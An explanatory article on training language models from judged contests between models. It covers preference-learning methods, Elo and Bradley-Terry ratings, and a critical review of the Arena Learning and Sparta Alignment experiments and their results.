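# Training language models on the winners of contests between models

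## How a contest between models becomes training data

Training on the winners of contests between models is a way to improve a large language model after its basic training. Several models answer the same prompt, a judge (usually also a language model) decides which answer is better, and developers turn the verdicts into training data for one or all of the models. The idea comes from public websites where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and by 2024 researchers had built training systems that used an automated version.

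Suppose three models explain to a ten-year-old why the sea is salty. Models A and B are large and capable, and T is the *target model*, the one its developers want to improve. A judge scores A's answer 8 out of 10, B's 7 and T's 5. The models that answer are the *contestants*, and a *battle* compares two contestants' answers to the same prompt and ends in a win or a draw. In this example, A beats B, and both beat T.

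The developers can use the contest in three ways. They can keep the prompt and A's answer as an imitation example and train T to reproduce the answer. They can keep *preference pairs*, each a prompt with a winning and a losing answer: A over T, B over T and A over B. T wrote neither answer in the last pair. Or they can use the score as a live reward, where T writes fresh answers during training, the judge scores each one, and the training pushes T towards whatever scores well.

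### Training on an example, a pair or a score

Imitation uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and SFT adjusts the model's weights to make a given answer more probable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, describes all the methods below in one scheme, in which each method chooses some text and multiplies the adjustment that would make it more probable by a coefficient. For SFT the coefficient is always 1, so A's answer counts the same whether it won by one point or by six.

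Preference pairs feed direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). For a prompt $x$ with winning answer $y_w$ and losing answer $y_l$, DPO minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. Here $g(y)$ measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen reference copy, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. At the start the two copies agree, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is $-\log(1/2)$, about 0.69. Now take the pair A over T. If training makes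 A's answer about 2.7 times as probable as before and T's old answer 2.7 times less probable, then with $\beta = 0.3$ the loss drops to about 0.44. (That is the value Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024) used in *Arena Learning*, the subject of the next section.)

The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall even while the winning answer becomes less probable, as long as the losing answer's probability falls faster. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order produce a larger update. The formula leaves out the judge's margin, so a pair scored 8 against 5 counts the same as one scored 8 against 7.

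In the standard recipe for direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, both answers come from the reference model. In a contest, the winner often comes from a different model, and sometimes the loser does too. When the model that produced the answers is not available, Rafailov and colleagues first train the reference model to imitate the winning answers, so that it starts closer to the data. This is one reason to run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before DPO.

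For live rewards the older method is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Developers first use preference pairs to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. The target model then writes answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable while maximising

$$\text{reward} - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

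The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from its reference copy. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing this drift. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the target model may collapse onto a single high-reward answer. The standard method therefore includes a guard against lost variety that plain SFT on winners lacks.

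PPO also needs a value model, typically about as large as the target model, to estimate how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without it. The target model writes a whole group of answers to one prompt (64 in that paper), and each answer's advantage is its reward $r_i$ compared with the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

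If three answers score 8, 7 and 5, the mean is 6.67, the standard deviation is 1.25 and the advantages are +1.07, +0.27 and −1.34. Training makes the first two answers more probable and the last one less probable. Here the margins between scores affect how strongly training changes each answer's probability. If all the answers score the same, the prompt provides no training signal.

In standard GRPO, all three answers would be T's own, even though the setup looks like a contest. Rivals enter only if the developers build them into the reward, for instance by rewarding T for beating A's answer. The reward can also come from a checker rather than a judge's opinion. The version in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives a reward of 1 if a checker finds the answer equivalent to the known solution and 0 otherwise.

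Stored battles, unlike live rewards, go out of date as the model improves. *DeepSeekMath* compared a model that imitated correct answers sampled from its own starting version with one that imitated correct answers sampled from its current version. The two did about equally well early on, but the second then pulled clearly ahead on both benchmarks. Similarly, once T has improved, it would no longer write its 5-point answer about the sea, so a pair built on that answer corrects a mistake T has stopped making. Systems that use stored battles can hold new ones after every round of training to keep the data current.

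### From human voters to model judges

The first of these contests were judged by people. In May 2023, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues presented *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a website where a visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. After a week, it had 4,700 votes on nine models. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, reports about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people by January 2024. The site still runs and is now called Arena.

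Human voting works well for ranking models, but it produces training data slowly, and outsiders get little of that data. Luo and colleagues estimated that a million human-voted battles take about a year, while a million judged by a model take nine days on sixteen graphics processors. They also complained that the voting site admits only some models and that other developers can obtain at most a tenth of the conversations.

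A *judge* here is a language model that receives a prompt and one or more answers, with instructions to grade them or pick the better one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes pairwise comparison, grading a single answer, and grading with a reference solution. Ten contestants make 45 pairs to compare per prompt, whereas grading their answers one at a time needs only ten calls. However, grading single answers can miss small differences, and the scores shift more than pairwise results do when a different model is the judge.

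Many systems mix these forms. The judge in Luo and colleagues' system is given both answers, scores each from 1 to 10 and explains the scores. The default setting of *JudgeArena* (2026), a toolkit for testing judges, also has the judge give two scores instead of a verdict. With this method, A would get one score against B and another against T, and the two could differ, so the 8, 7 and 5 above are a simplification. A reward model, as *JudgeBench* (2024) explains, scores each answer independently of the other.

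The case for trusting a model to judge these contests rested at first on one result from 2023. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time, as often as the humans agreed with each other. Model judges have known faults, such as favouring whichever answer comes first, so Zheng, Chiang and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders. They counted a win only if the same answer won both times, and otherwise recorded a tie.

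### Ratings, and what a gap in them means

A pile of battle results becomes a ranking by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each contestant a strength $\xi$ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}.$$

The Elo rating, which comes from chess, uses the same curve in different units:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

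where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings and $E_A$ is A's expected score, with a draw worth half a win. One unit of $\xi$ is about 174 Elo points.

Equal Elo ratings mean an even chance of winning, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Most gaps in the training literature are much smaller. A 29-point lead gives an expected win rate of about 54%, or roughly eight more wins than losses in a hundred battles. An 89-point lead gives about 62.5%, or 25 more wins than losses. Both leads come from experiments by Luo and colleagues.

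The original Elo system updates ratings after each game. The new rating is $R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is the actual result and $K$ sets the step size. With $K = 4$, the value that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives for Chatbot Arena, a win between equals moves two points from the loser to the winner. Updating after each game suits chess players because their skill changes over time, but a language model with fixed weights doesn't change, so the order of its games only adds noise to its rating. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated a thousand matches between two nearly equal models in *Elo Uncovered* and found that a single ordering could rank the weaker model higher. The ratings became stable only when they averaged over a hundred or more reshufflings.

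In December 2023, Chatbot Arena replaced the running update with a method that fits Bradley-Terry strengths to all battles at once, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post by the group behind the site, describes the change. The name "Elo" remained in use, and the "Elo" scores of Luo and colleagues are also Bradley-Terry fits.

The usual way to train a reward model and the derivation of DPO both assume the same Bradley-Terry curve, but with strengths that belong to single answers instead of whole models. A good model can write a bad answer, and apparently this happens a lot. In a large sample of English-language battles from Arena, differences between the models' average scores account for only 9% of the variance in judged scores, according to *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026). Some of the remaining variance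 must come from prompts that are hard for every model, so the figure doesn't show that weaker models often beat stronger ones. But the remainder is large enough that they might, and if they do, picking the winner for each prompt could give better data than always copying the top-ranked model.

### What winner-only distillation throws away

The simplest way to use battles is *winner-only distillation*, which trains the target model to imitate the winning answers and discards the losing ones. It requires only ordinary SFT, but it loses most of the information in the judge's verdicts.

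The conversion to training data discards the losing answer, and with it any direct evidence of what T does wrong. T learns to write more like A, but nothing in the data identifies T's own habit as a mistake. The conversion also discards the judge's reasons and the margin of victory, unless the developers first use the margin to filter the battles. If A won because its chemistry was right, T is still trained to copy its tone and bullet points along with the chemistry, because the data doesn't show which of them decided the contest.

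Draws disappear too, and they are common. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports on a four-day arena in which 1,291 human votes passed quality checks. Of these, 159 were ties and 129 were votes that both answers were bad, so 22% of the battles had no winner. Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), and the "both are bad" verdict alone averaged 17.1%.

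If only winners are recorded, a tie between two excellent answers adds nothing to the training set, even though both would be good examples for T to imitate. A battle between two bad answers should add nothing, but if the judge has to pick a winner, the less bad answer enters the training set with nothing to distinguish it from other winners.

Keeping only the relative verdict does have an advantage, because people's preferences between answers can stay stable while their standard for a good enough answer changes. Chen and colleagues followed fourteen pairs of unchanged models through 2023 and 2024, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose in every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Across their 2024 data, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat. A judge model with fixed weights should drift less than people, so this is a weaker reason to discard absolute judgments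 in automated contests than in human ones.

### What the contest has to prove

In the example, the developers could have skipped the judge and trained T on A's answers to every prompt. Preference pairs don't require a contest either. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, describe an Intel dataset that simply labels GPT-4's answers as winners and those of LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model, as losers. They also test a method in which the target model writes all the answers and a reward model picks the best and the worst. A contest between models is worth running only if it works better than these simpler methods. It might do so by finding the prompts on which T is weak, or by identifying those where B's answer is better than A's.

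Imitating one winner per prompt narrows the range of what T learns to write. It can also pass on shared bias, meaning errors or tastes that several contestants have in common with each other or with the judge. Shared errors are harder to detect because comparisons cancel them out. Bradley-Terry depends only on the difference between two strengths, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so a fault that lowers every answer's score by two points changes neither result. Suppose A, B and T all tell the ten-year-old the same falsehood about salt. If the judge detects it, all three scores drop and A still wins. If the judge shares the error, none of the scores drop. A judge that also favors the claim may pick the answer that states it most confidently, and T will then learn to imitate that answer.

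## Arena Learning: training a target model on the battles it loses

Arena Learning was the first full system of this kind. Luo and colleagues at Microsoft and Tsinghua University built it in 2024 to find the prompts on which a target model loses to other models, train the target on the winning answers, and repeat the battles with the improved model. All the models they used are long outdated, but the work still matters because they reran parts of the training with one component changed, which gives some idea of how much the battles themselves contributed.

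On Microsoft's research site, Luo and colleagues say Arena Learning played a "pivotal role" in the success of WizardLM-2, an earlier family of chat models from the same team.

The experiments appear in two versions, a preprint from July 2024 and *WizardArena*, a paper by Luo, Sun and colleagues for the NeurIPS conference later that year. *WizardArena* gives different numbers for several of the same experiments, and in places the two versions are hard to reconcile.

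### One round of battles and training

The target model, WizardLM-β, starts as Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters that has had only its basic training. Luo and colleagues first fine-tune it into a working but weak chatbot, using 10,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that people had with ChatGPT and posted online.

The prompts for the battles come from public datasets. Luo and colleagues removed toxic conversations, very short prompts, duplicates, non-English text and prompts that closely resembled the test benchmarks. That left 276,000 prompts, which they split at random into nine parts of about 30,000. Each round of training uses up three parts.

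The target has three rivals: Command R+, a large model from Cohere; Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba; and OpenChat-3.5, a small open model about the size of the target. The judge, Meta's Llama3-70B-Instruct, scores both answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. It scores every pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, to offset any effect of position. Luo and colleagues don't say how they combine the two sets of scores when these disagree. No contestant comes from the Llama family, so any preference the judge has for its own family is unlikely to have biased the choice of winners.

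A round then has three stages:

1. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), all four models answer the prompts in one part. Where the target loses by a set margin, it learns to reproduce the winner's answer.
2. For direct preference optimization (DPO), the newly trained target meets the same rivals on a second part, and the winning and losing answers become preference pairs.
3. For proximal policy optimization (PPO), the target battles on a third part, and the resulting pairs train the reward model.

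The best version of the target enters the next of three rounds, which repeats the stages on three new parts. The training sets accumulate, so the SFT stage in round three uses the examples from all three rounds as well as the original ShareGPT conversations.

In the preprint, the SFT margin is 3 points in round one. In the earlier example about the salty sea, A's 8-to-5 win over T just meets this margin, but B's two-point win over T does not. Luo and colleagues lowered the margin to 1 point for the later rounds because the target was losing less often. Even so, the number of new SFT examples fell from 14,600 to 11,300 and then to 7,800. With fixed rivals, the method produces fewer new examples as the target improves. The examples that remained were harder. Their average difficulty rating rose from 4.7 for the unfiltered prompts to 7.4 in round three, and mathematics, coding and reasoning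 made up a growing share.

Only the SFT stage trains solely on battles that the target loses. The preference pairs also include many battles between two rivals. In the conference version, Luo and colleagues count which models wrote the winning and losing answers. In round one, the target wrote one of the two answers in about half of the 20,400 DPO pairs. By round three, it wrote one in only 38% of 17,600 pairs, and OpenChat wrote nearly two thirds of the losing answers. The target was by then rated well above OpenChat, so much of this data taught it to avoid the faults of a weaker model.

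### Results over three rounds

To measure progress, the team built a test called WizardArena. It has 2,000 prompts, half chosen for variety and half because GPT-4 rated them as especially demanding. Models battle each other on all of them, Llama3-70B judges, and the results give each model an Elo rating. The preprint also gives scores on several outside benchmarks. Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts and a GPT-4 judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 reports a win rate that corrects for the length of answers, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Luo and colleagues report these results for the 7B model:

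| Version of the target | WizardArena Elo | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 871 | 5.2 | 8.2 | 54.4 |
| After round one | 1214 | 19.8 | 25.1 | 61.5 |
| After round two | 1246 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 64.0 |
| After round three | 1274 | 31.5 | 34.2 | 65.7 |

The first round brought 343 of the 403 Elo points gained, and the second and third added only 32 and 28. The later rounds made up a larger share of the improvement on Arena-Hard, where the three gains were 14.6, 6.5 and 5.2 points, so they were probably worth running.

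The Elo gain also looks bigger than it would on Chatbot Arena, where humans vote. Voters there put GPT-4o 257 points above Mistral-7B-Instruct, Mistral AI's own chat version of the base model, but the two are 501 points apart on WizardArena. The target started slightly below Mistral-7B-Instruct and finished level with Starling-LM-7B-Beta, and human voters put those two models only 99 points apart. If voters ranked the target alongside the same models as the judge does, its gain on the human scale would be roughly 100 points. With a 403-point gain, the final model would be expected to beat the starting model about 91% of the time, compared with about 64% for a 100-point gain.

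The target overtook OpenChat (rated 1045), one of the models it learned from, but stayed below Qwen1.5-72B (1321) and Command R+ (1337). The team also trained a much larger target, based on Mixtral-8x22B, against WizardLM-2-8x22B, GPT-4o and an older GPT-4 model. Its rating rose from 889 to 1349, still below all three rivals. In both runs, the target seems to be catching up with the models it learned from. WizardLM-2 was itself partly a product of Arena Learning.

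Most of the first-round gain came from imitation. In the preprint, the SFT stage raised the target's rating from 871 to 1117, DPO added 70 points and PPO another 27. The conference version also reports ratings for each stage of the later rounds, and they don't rise steadily. The rating was 1205 after the first PPO stage, fell to 1139 after the next SFT stage, and reached 1246 after DPO and PPO. In round three it dipped the same way, to 1201, before reaching 1274. PPO, the last stage of each round, improved on DPO by only 9 points in round two and 6 in round three.

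### How much of the gain came from the contest

For the first SFT stage, Luo and colleagues tried other ways of choosing data from the same pool. They compared examples that the contest selected with the full set of 30,000, with a random sample, and with two published methods for choosing training prompts: INSTAG, which selects complex instructions, and IFD, which scores how difficult an instruction is for a model to follow. Both versions of the work report the test:

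| Data for the first SFT stage | Examples | Elo, preprint | Elo, conference version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 30,000 | 1079 | 1027 |
| Random sample | 10,000 | 1072 | 1012 |
| IFD | 10,000 | 1091 | 1035 |
| INSTAG | 10,000 | 1096 | 1038 |
| Contest | 10,000 | 1108 | 1049 |

In the preprint, training on 10,000 contest-selected examples raised the target model's rating 29 points more than training on all 30,000 original examples, and 36 points more than training on the random sample. Selection therefore meant the model needed less data. But the random sample alone raised the rating by 201 points from its starting value of 871, so 85% of the gain in this step did not require a contest. The starting model had seen so few examples that almost any reasonable data helped it.

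Results favour the contest more on MT-Bench, a smaller test in which a GPT-4 judge marks answers out of ten. The target model's score rose from 6.41 to 6.77 with the random sample and to 7.23 with the contest's selection, so the random sample accounts for less than half of the improvement.

These comparisons depend on what answers the "original data" held, which Luo and colleagues leave unclear. The prompts came from datasets that already include answers, among them Alpaca, FLAN, OpenOrca and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million conversations with various chatbots. In the conference version, Luo and colleagues say that Command R+ wrote the answers for the contest, INSTAG and IFD selections, "rather than the original existing responses". They say nothing explicit about the full set or the random sample. The natural reading is that those two kept the old answers. If so, the contest's advantage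 over them reflects both better-chosen prompts and answers from a different source.

The comparison with INSTAG and IFD avoids this problem because Command R+ wrote the answers in all three cases. The contest beats INSTAG by 11 Elo points, an expected win rate of 51.6%. On MT-Bench the difference is 0.06 points. The error margins around the Elo ratings barely separate the two methods. Those margins come from resampling the test battles, so they don't show how much the rating would change if the team trained the same model twice. As a way to choose prompts, the contest did about as well as INSTAG or slightly better, but INSTAG needs no rival or judge.

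The size of the margin mattered more. When Luo and colleagues set it to 0 in the preprint, they trained the target on about 30,000 winning answers and its rating reached 1047. A margin of 3 cut the data to 14,600 examples and raised the rating to 1117. The smaller amount of data can't explain the gain, because the random third of the original data did no better than the whole. More likely, the target learns little from a rival's answer that is only as good as its own or barely better. For DPO, a margin of 2 scored 22 points higher than a margin of 0.

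However, training with no margin, on about 30,000 prompts with the contest's winning answers, gave a score of 1047, while training on the original data, also 30,000 examples, gave 1079. Taken at face value, the winning answers were worse training material than the datasets' original answers. The preprint and the conference version also conflict. In the preprint, a battle against Command R+ alone gives a lower score (1028) than a random sample of original data (1072), but in the conference version it gives a higher one (1049 against 1012). Either the experiments differed in ways that Luo and colleagues don't describe, or ratings vary by 30 points or more from one training run to the next. Either way, a 29-point advantage is weak evidence.

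### What the rivals add

The case for using contests to choose answers is stronger. The preprint compares several ways of holding the battles for the same SFT stage. After training on battles with a single rival, the target scored 924 with OpenChat, 1015 with Qwen1.5-72B and 1028 with Command R+. With all three rivals on every prompt, it scored 1117, 89 points more than with the best single rival.

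Luo and colleagues also split the prompts into three groups and gave each group a different rival, so the target met all three models but only one on any prompt. The target then scored 1046. Letting all three compete on every prompt added 71 points, so variety among the teachers alone doesn't explain the gain. This is the best evidence in either version that a contest does more than copying from a good model would. Adding OpenChat, the weakest rival, to a contest with the other two still raised the score from 1095 to 1117.

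The test still leaves two explanations open. With three rivals, the judge can pick the best of three answers, but the target also has three chances to lose by the margin, so more prompts qualify and the training set covers more of its weak spots. The team could have separated these explanations by taking the prompts from the three-rival contest and training on Command R+'s answer to each one.

Adding more rivals helped further, with diminishing returns. The SFT stage reached 1159 when the team added the models ranked from Command R+ down to OpenChat. They stayed with three rivals because the number of pairs to judge grows with the square of the number of models.

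Using stronger rivals helped at least as much as using more of them. When the team repeated round one against GPT-4o, the older GPT-4 model and WizardLM-2-8x22B, the 7B target scored 47 points higher after SFT, 45 after DPO and 52 after PPO. It finished that round at 1266, almost exactly its score after three rounds against the weaker rivals. At least by this measure, a developer with access to the stronger rivals could apparently have skipped two rounds of battles.

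The conference version also includes a rough test of what winner-only distillation loses. After SFT on one part of the prompts, the target scored 1063. Luo and colleagues then used a second part, of 30,000 prompts, in different ways. Imitating the winners raised the score by 61 points to 1124. Training on preference pairs raised it more than twice as much, to 1198 with DPO and 1205 with PPO. The two treatments don't use exactly the same battles, since the pairs include those between rivals, but the difference is much larger than most others in these experiments. DPO and PPO also beat imitation on MT-Bench, scoring 7.35 and 7.29 against 7.15.

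### The same judge selects the data and scores the result

Llama3-70B picks the answers that the target learns from, and it also judges the battles behind the headline Elo rating. If it favours long and detailed answers, for example, those answers win, the target learns to write them, and the same judge favours them again in the test. The rating would go up whether or not the answers had improved. Model judges now often serve in both roles, as Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Justice or Prejudice?*. Judges do have systematic preferences, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *UDA* that these lead different judges to different rankings.

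WizardArena is also less independent of the training than a final test should be. The team used its ratings to pick the rivals, set the margins and decide which version of the target would enter the next round. The test prompts also seem to come from the same pool as the training prompts, although the team removed training prompts that closely matched test prompts.

Luo and colleagues defend the judge by comparing it with GPT-4. In the preprint, the two judges' rankings of 17 models have a rank correlation above 99%. But the 17 don't include WizardLM-β, the model trained on the judge's choices. The two judges could still disagree about that model, even if they agree about models that never trained on either judge's choices.

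The conference version reports a more relevant check, in which professional annotators judged the final target against its three rivals on 200 prompts. Luo and colleagues compared the annotators' verdicts with those of the judge model, Llama3-70B. Excluding ties, the target won 34.1% of its battles with Command R+ according to the judge and 31.8% according to the humans. The figures were 41.3% and 37.7% against Qwen1.5-72B, and 79.7% and 82.1% against OpenChat. The judge's figures were slightly higher in the two harder matches, but with so few battles, differences of this size could easily be chance. The results don't suggest that the target had learned to match the judge's preferences at the expense of human ones. The check compares only totals, not verdicts on individual prompts, and omits the starting model, so it doesn't show how much the target improved in human judgment.

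Some of the outside benchmarks avoid the problem partly and others completely. Arena-Hard and MT-Bench use GPT-4 as the judge, so a preference peculiar to Llama3-70B shouldn't raise the scores, but one that both judges share still could. The target model was also trained on material somewhat like Arena-Hard's. According to *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Arena-Hard's prompts come from collections of real chatbot conversations, including Chatbot Arena. The training pool included conversations from services run by the same organisation.

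The target model improved on tests scored against an answer key, and these gains can't be explained by the preferences of the judge, Llama3-70B. On multiple-choice tests, its score rose by 11.3 points on MMLU and by about 10 on ARC (science questions), 12 on HellaSwag (choosing the right continuation of a text) and 8 on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The conference version adds GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the target's score rose from 25.3% to 45.6% in the first round.

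The other problem, the weak starting point, remains with these benchmarks. The target began with the second-lowest HellaSwag score that Luo and colleagues list, below several models of its own size. Three rounds of battles raised its MMLU score to 65.7%, about the same as those of two other small models trained by different methods, OpenChat-3.5 (65.0%) and Starling-LM-7B-Beta (65.1%).

The method does much better in the comparison on Arena-Hard, where the target scored 31.5, against 23.0 for Starling and 33.1 for Command R+. On MMLU, it remained 10 points behind Command R+. The target seems to have learned to write answers that judges rate almost as highly as its teacher's without acquiring the teacher's knowledge. However, probably no training method could fit everything a far larger model knows into 7 billion parameters.

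The experiments don't include a full run without battles. Such a run would take the same starting model, train it to imitate Command R+ on the same number of prompts, and then apply DPO and PPO using pairs that need no battles, such as Command R+'s answers ranked above the target's own. Luo and colleagues tested alternatives for single stages but not for the whole three-round process, so their results don't show how many of the 403 points came from the battles.

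All of these numbers come from the team that invented the method, though outside developers have reused the recipe. Hugging Face's *Improving performance with Arena Learning in post training* (2024), a community article, provides scripts for rebuilding the training data, but no trained model or scores. Its script for removing training prompts that resemble the benchmarks mistakenly compares the training prompts with each other, an error that would matter in a real replication. syv-ai's *OpenArena*, an open-source tool, also turns judged battles between models into datasets.

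### Who writes the winning answers

The preprint counts how many of the SFT examples came from each rival, which gives an early look at whether a contest narrows the range of teachers:

| SFT examples by source | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 6,900 | 5,800 | 4,100 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 5,500 | 4,200 | 3,000 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 2,200 | 1,300 | 700 |

In round one, the top-ranked rival wrote fewer than half of the winning answers. OpenChat wrote 15% of them, although its rating is almost 300 points below Command R+'s. This fits the idea that the best model overall often isn't the best on a given prompt. Some of OpenChat's wins may be the judge's mistakes, but the improvement from adding OpenChat to the contest suggests a good number were deserved.

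By round three OpenChat's share had dropped to 9%. A single number for this kind of concentration is the effective number of sources,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of examples that come from source $i$. Three equal sources give 3, and a single source gives 1. The shares in round one were 47%, 38% and 15%, so the effective number was 2.6. It then fell to 2.4 in round two and 2.3 in round three. The concentration in the data that the target actually trained on is milder, because the SFT sets accumulate: across all three rounds together, the battles supplied the equivalent of 2.5 equal sources.

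The decline occurred because the target lost fewer battles to OpenChat as it improved, and the battles it still lost by a wide enough margin were mostly against the two large models. In the DPO data, Luo and colleagues found that OpenChat's share of the winning answers, which DPO teaches the target to favour, fell from 10% to 4% by the last round. The target's own share rose from 6% to 14%, and the effective number of sources stayed at about 2.7. Three rounds are too few to show whether training the target on its own winning answers eventually reduces the variety of its output, and the team counted only where the answers came from, not how much they differed.

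## Sparta and Stackelberg Alignment: pools in which every model competes and judges

*Sparta Alignment* (Jiang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) puts ten models in a pool where each one answers prompts, scores the others' answers and trains on the results. Arena Learning instead relies on a single outside judge that never competes or learns. Sparta also has no fixed target model, so the developers keep whichever of the ten turns out best.

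Sparta is a response to two weaknesses that Jiang and colleagues see in self-training, in which one model grades its own answers and learns from the grades. A model tends to favour its own answers, and those answers tend to resemble each other, which leaves little to learn from. In a pool, the answers come from different models, and no model judges its own battles.

### How a Sparta battle works

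For each prompt, the system picks one contestant at random. With probability 0.6, it also picks the opponent at random. Otherwise, it draws the opponent from the five models whose *reputation scores* are closest to the first contestant's. This is meant to produce many battles between near equals, but the matching is loose because five is more than half of the nine possible opponents.

Both contestants answer, and the other eight models score each answer out of ten. An answer's final score is an average of these scores, weighted by the judges' reputations:

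$$\bar{s}_i = \frac{\sum_k R_k \, s_i^{(k)}}{\sum_k R_k}$$

where $R_k$ is the reputation of judge $k$ and $s_i^{(k)}$ is the score it gives to contestant $i$. The higher average wins, and the two answers become a preference pair. (In the published algorithm a tie counts as a win for the second contestant, so some pairs may have no difference in quality behind them.)

Take a pool of only five models, in which A fights T and the other three judge:

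| Judge | Reputation | Score for A | Score for T |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 5 | 8 |

A plain average gives both answers 6.67. The judges who prefer A's answer have better reputations, so A wins with a weighted average of 6.87 to T's 6.53. In *Improving Large Vision and Language Models* (2025), models that answer questions about images also score each other, but the reward is the plain average.

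The battle then changes the reputations of both contestants:

$$R_i \leftarrow R_i + \kappa \,(\bar{s}_i - \bar{s}_j)\,\tanh(\sigma_i)\,\max\big(|\Phi(z_i) - \Phi(z_j)|,\ \epsilon\big), \qquad z_i = \frac{R_i - R_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}$$

The constant $\kappa$ is 1 in the experiments. The score gap is +0.33 for A and −0.33 for T, and a larger gap moves reputations more. The term $\sigma_i$ measures how much a model's reputation has fluctuated lately, and $\tanh$ maps it into the range from 0 to 1, so a settled reputation moves slowly. The last factor depends on the distance between the two reputations, which $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, converts into an estimated chance of winning. The factor is near 1 when the reputations are far apart, and the small constant $\epsilon$ keeps it above 0 when they are equal.

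Suppose A has a reputation of 11 and a fluctuation of 0.5, while T has a reputation of 10 and a fluctuation of 1. Then $\tanh(\sigma)$ is 0.46 for A and 0.76 for T, and the last factor is 0.63 for both. A's reputation rises by 0.10 and T's falls by 0.16.

The last factor uses the absolute difference, so it is the same whoever wins, although Jiang and colleagues describe it as a larger reward for beating a stronger opponent. If T had won by the same margin, it would have gained 0.16 and A would have lost 0.10. Elo ratings, by contrast, move more after an upset than after an expected win. Under Sparta's rule, the favourite gains more from beating a much weaker model than from beating a near equal by the same margin. This may be part of the reason the pool separates into lasting tiers of high and low reputation, as Jiang and colleagues report.

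Another rule reduces the voting weight of models with low reputations. In round two, the lowest-ranked model loses its vote. In round three, the second lowest keeps a tenth of its weight, in round four the third lowest keeps a fifth, and so on. These cuts are permanent, even if the model later climbs the ranking. By round eight, seven of the ten models have lost some or all of their vote. If all ten had equal reputations, the other three would hold 59% of the total voting weight.

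At the end of each round, every model trains on all the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), including pairs from the battles it won or lost and from the far larger number it only judged.

### Results on twelve tests

All ten models started as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 7 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned each copy on a different dataset, such as code, scientific literature or chatbot conversations, and then ran eight rounds of 1,000 prompts each.

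They compared the result with the best of the ten models before the contest and with four methods that train a single model. In Self-Rewarding, the model grades its own answers, and in Meta-Rewarding it also grades its own grading. SPIN requires reference answers and trains the model to prefer them over its own. In SPPO, a model competes against itself and an outside reward model judges.

| Test | Best model before the contest | Best of the four other methods | Sparta |
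|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | .599 | .623 | .662 |
| Normad (social norms), by country | .688 | .699 | .688 |
| Normad, by value | .681 | .696 | .715 |
| Normad, by rule of thumb | .700 | .707 | .707 |
| Knowledge Crosswords | .550 | .580 | .560 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | .778 | .785 | .813 |
| COM² (common sense), out of 10 | 5.27 | 5.74 | 6.35 |
| MATH, easy | .516 | .516 | .530 |
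| MATH, medium | .389 | .385 | .396 |
| MATH, hard | .199 | .210 | .212 |
| Alpaca (instructions), out of 10 | 5.36 | 5.56 | 7.12 |
| TruthfulQA | .410 | .421 | .424 |

Jiang and colleagues count Sparta as best on ten of the twelve, including a tie on one Normad subset. Many of the leads are small. Each Normad subset has only 132 test questions, so the rise from .681 to .715 is four or five more correct answers.

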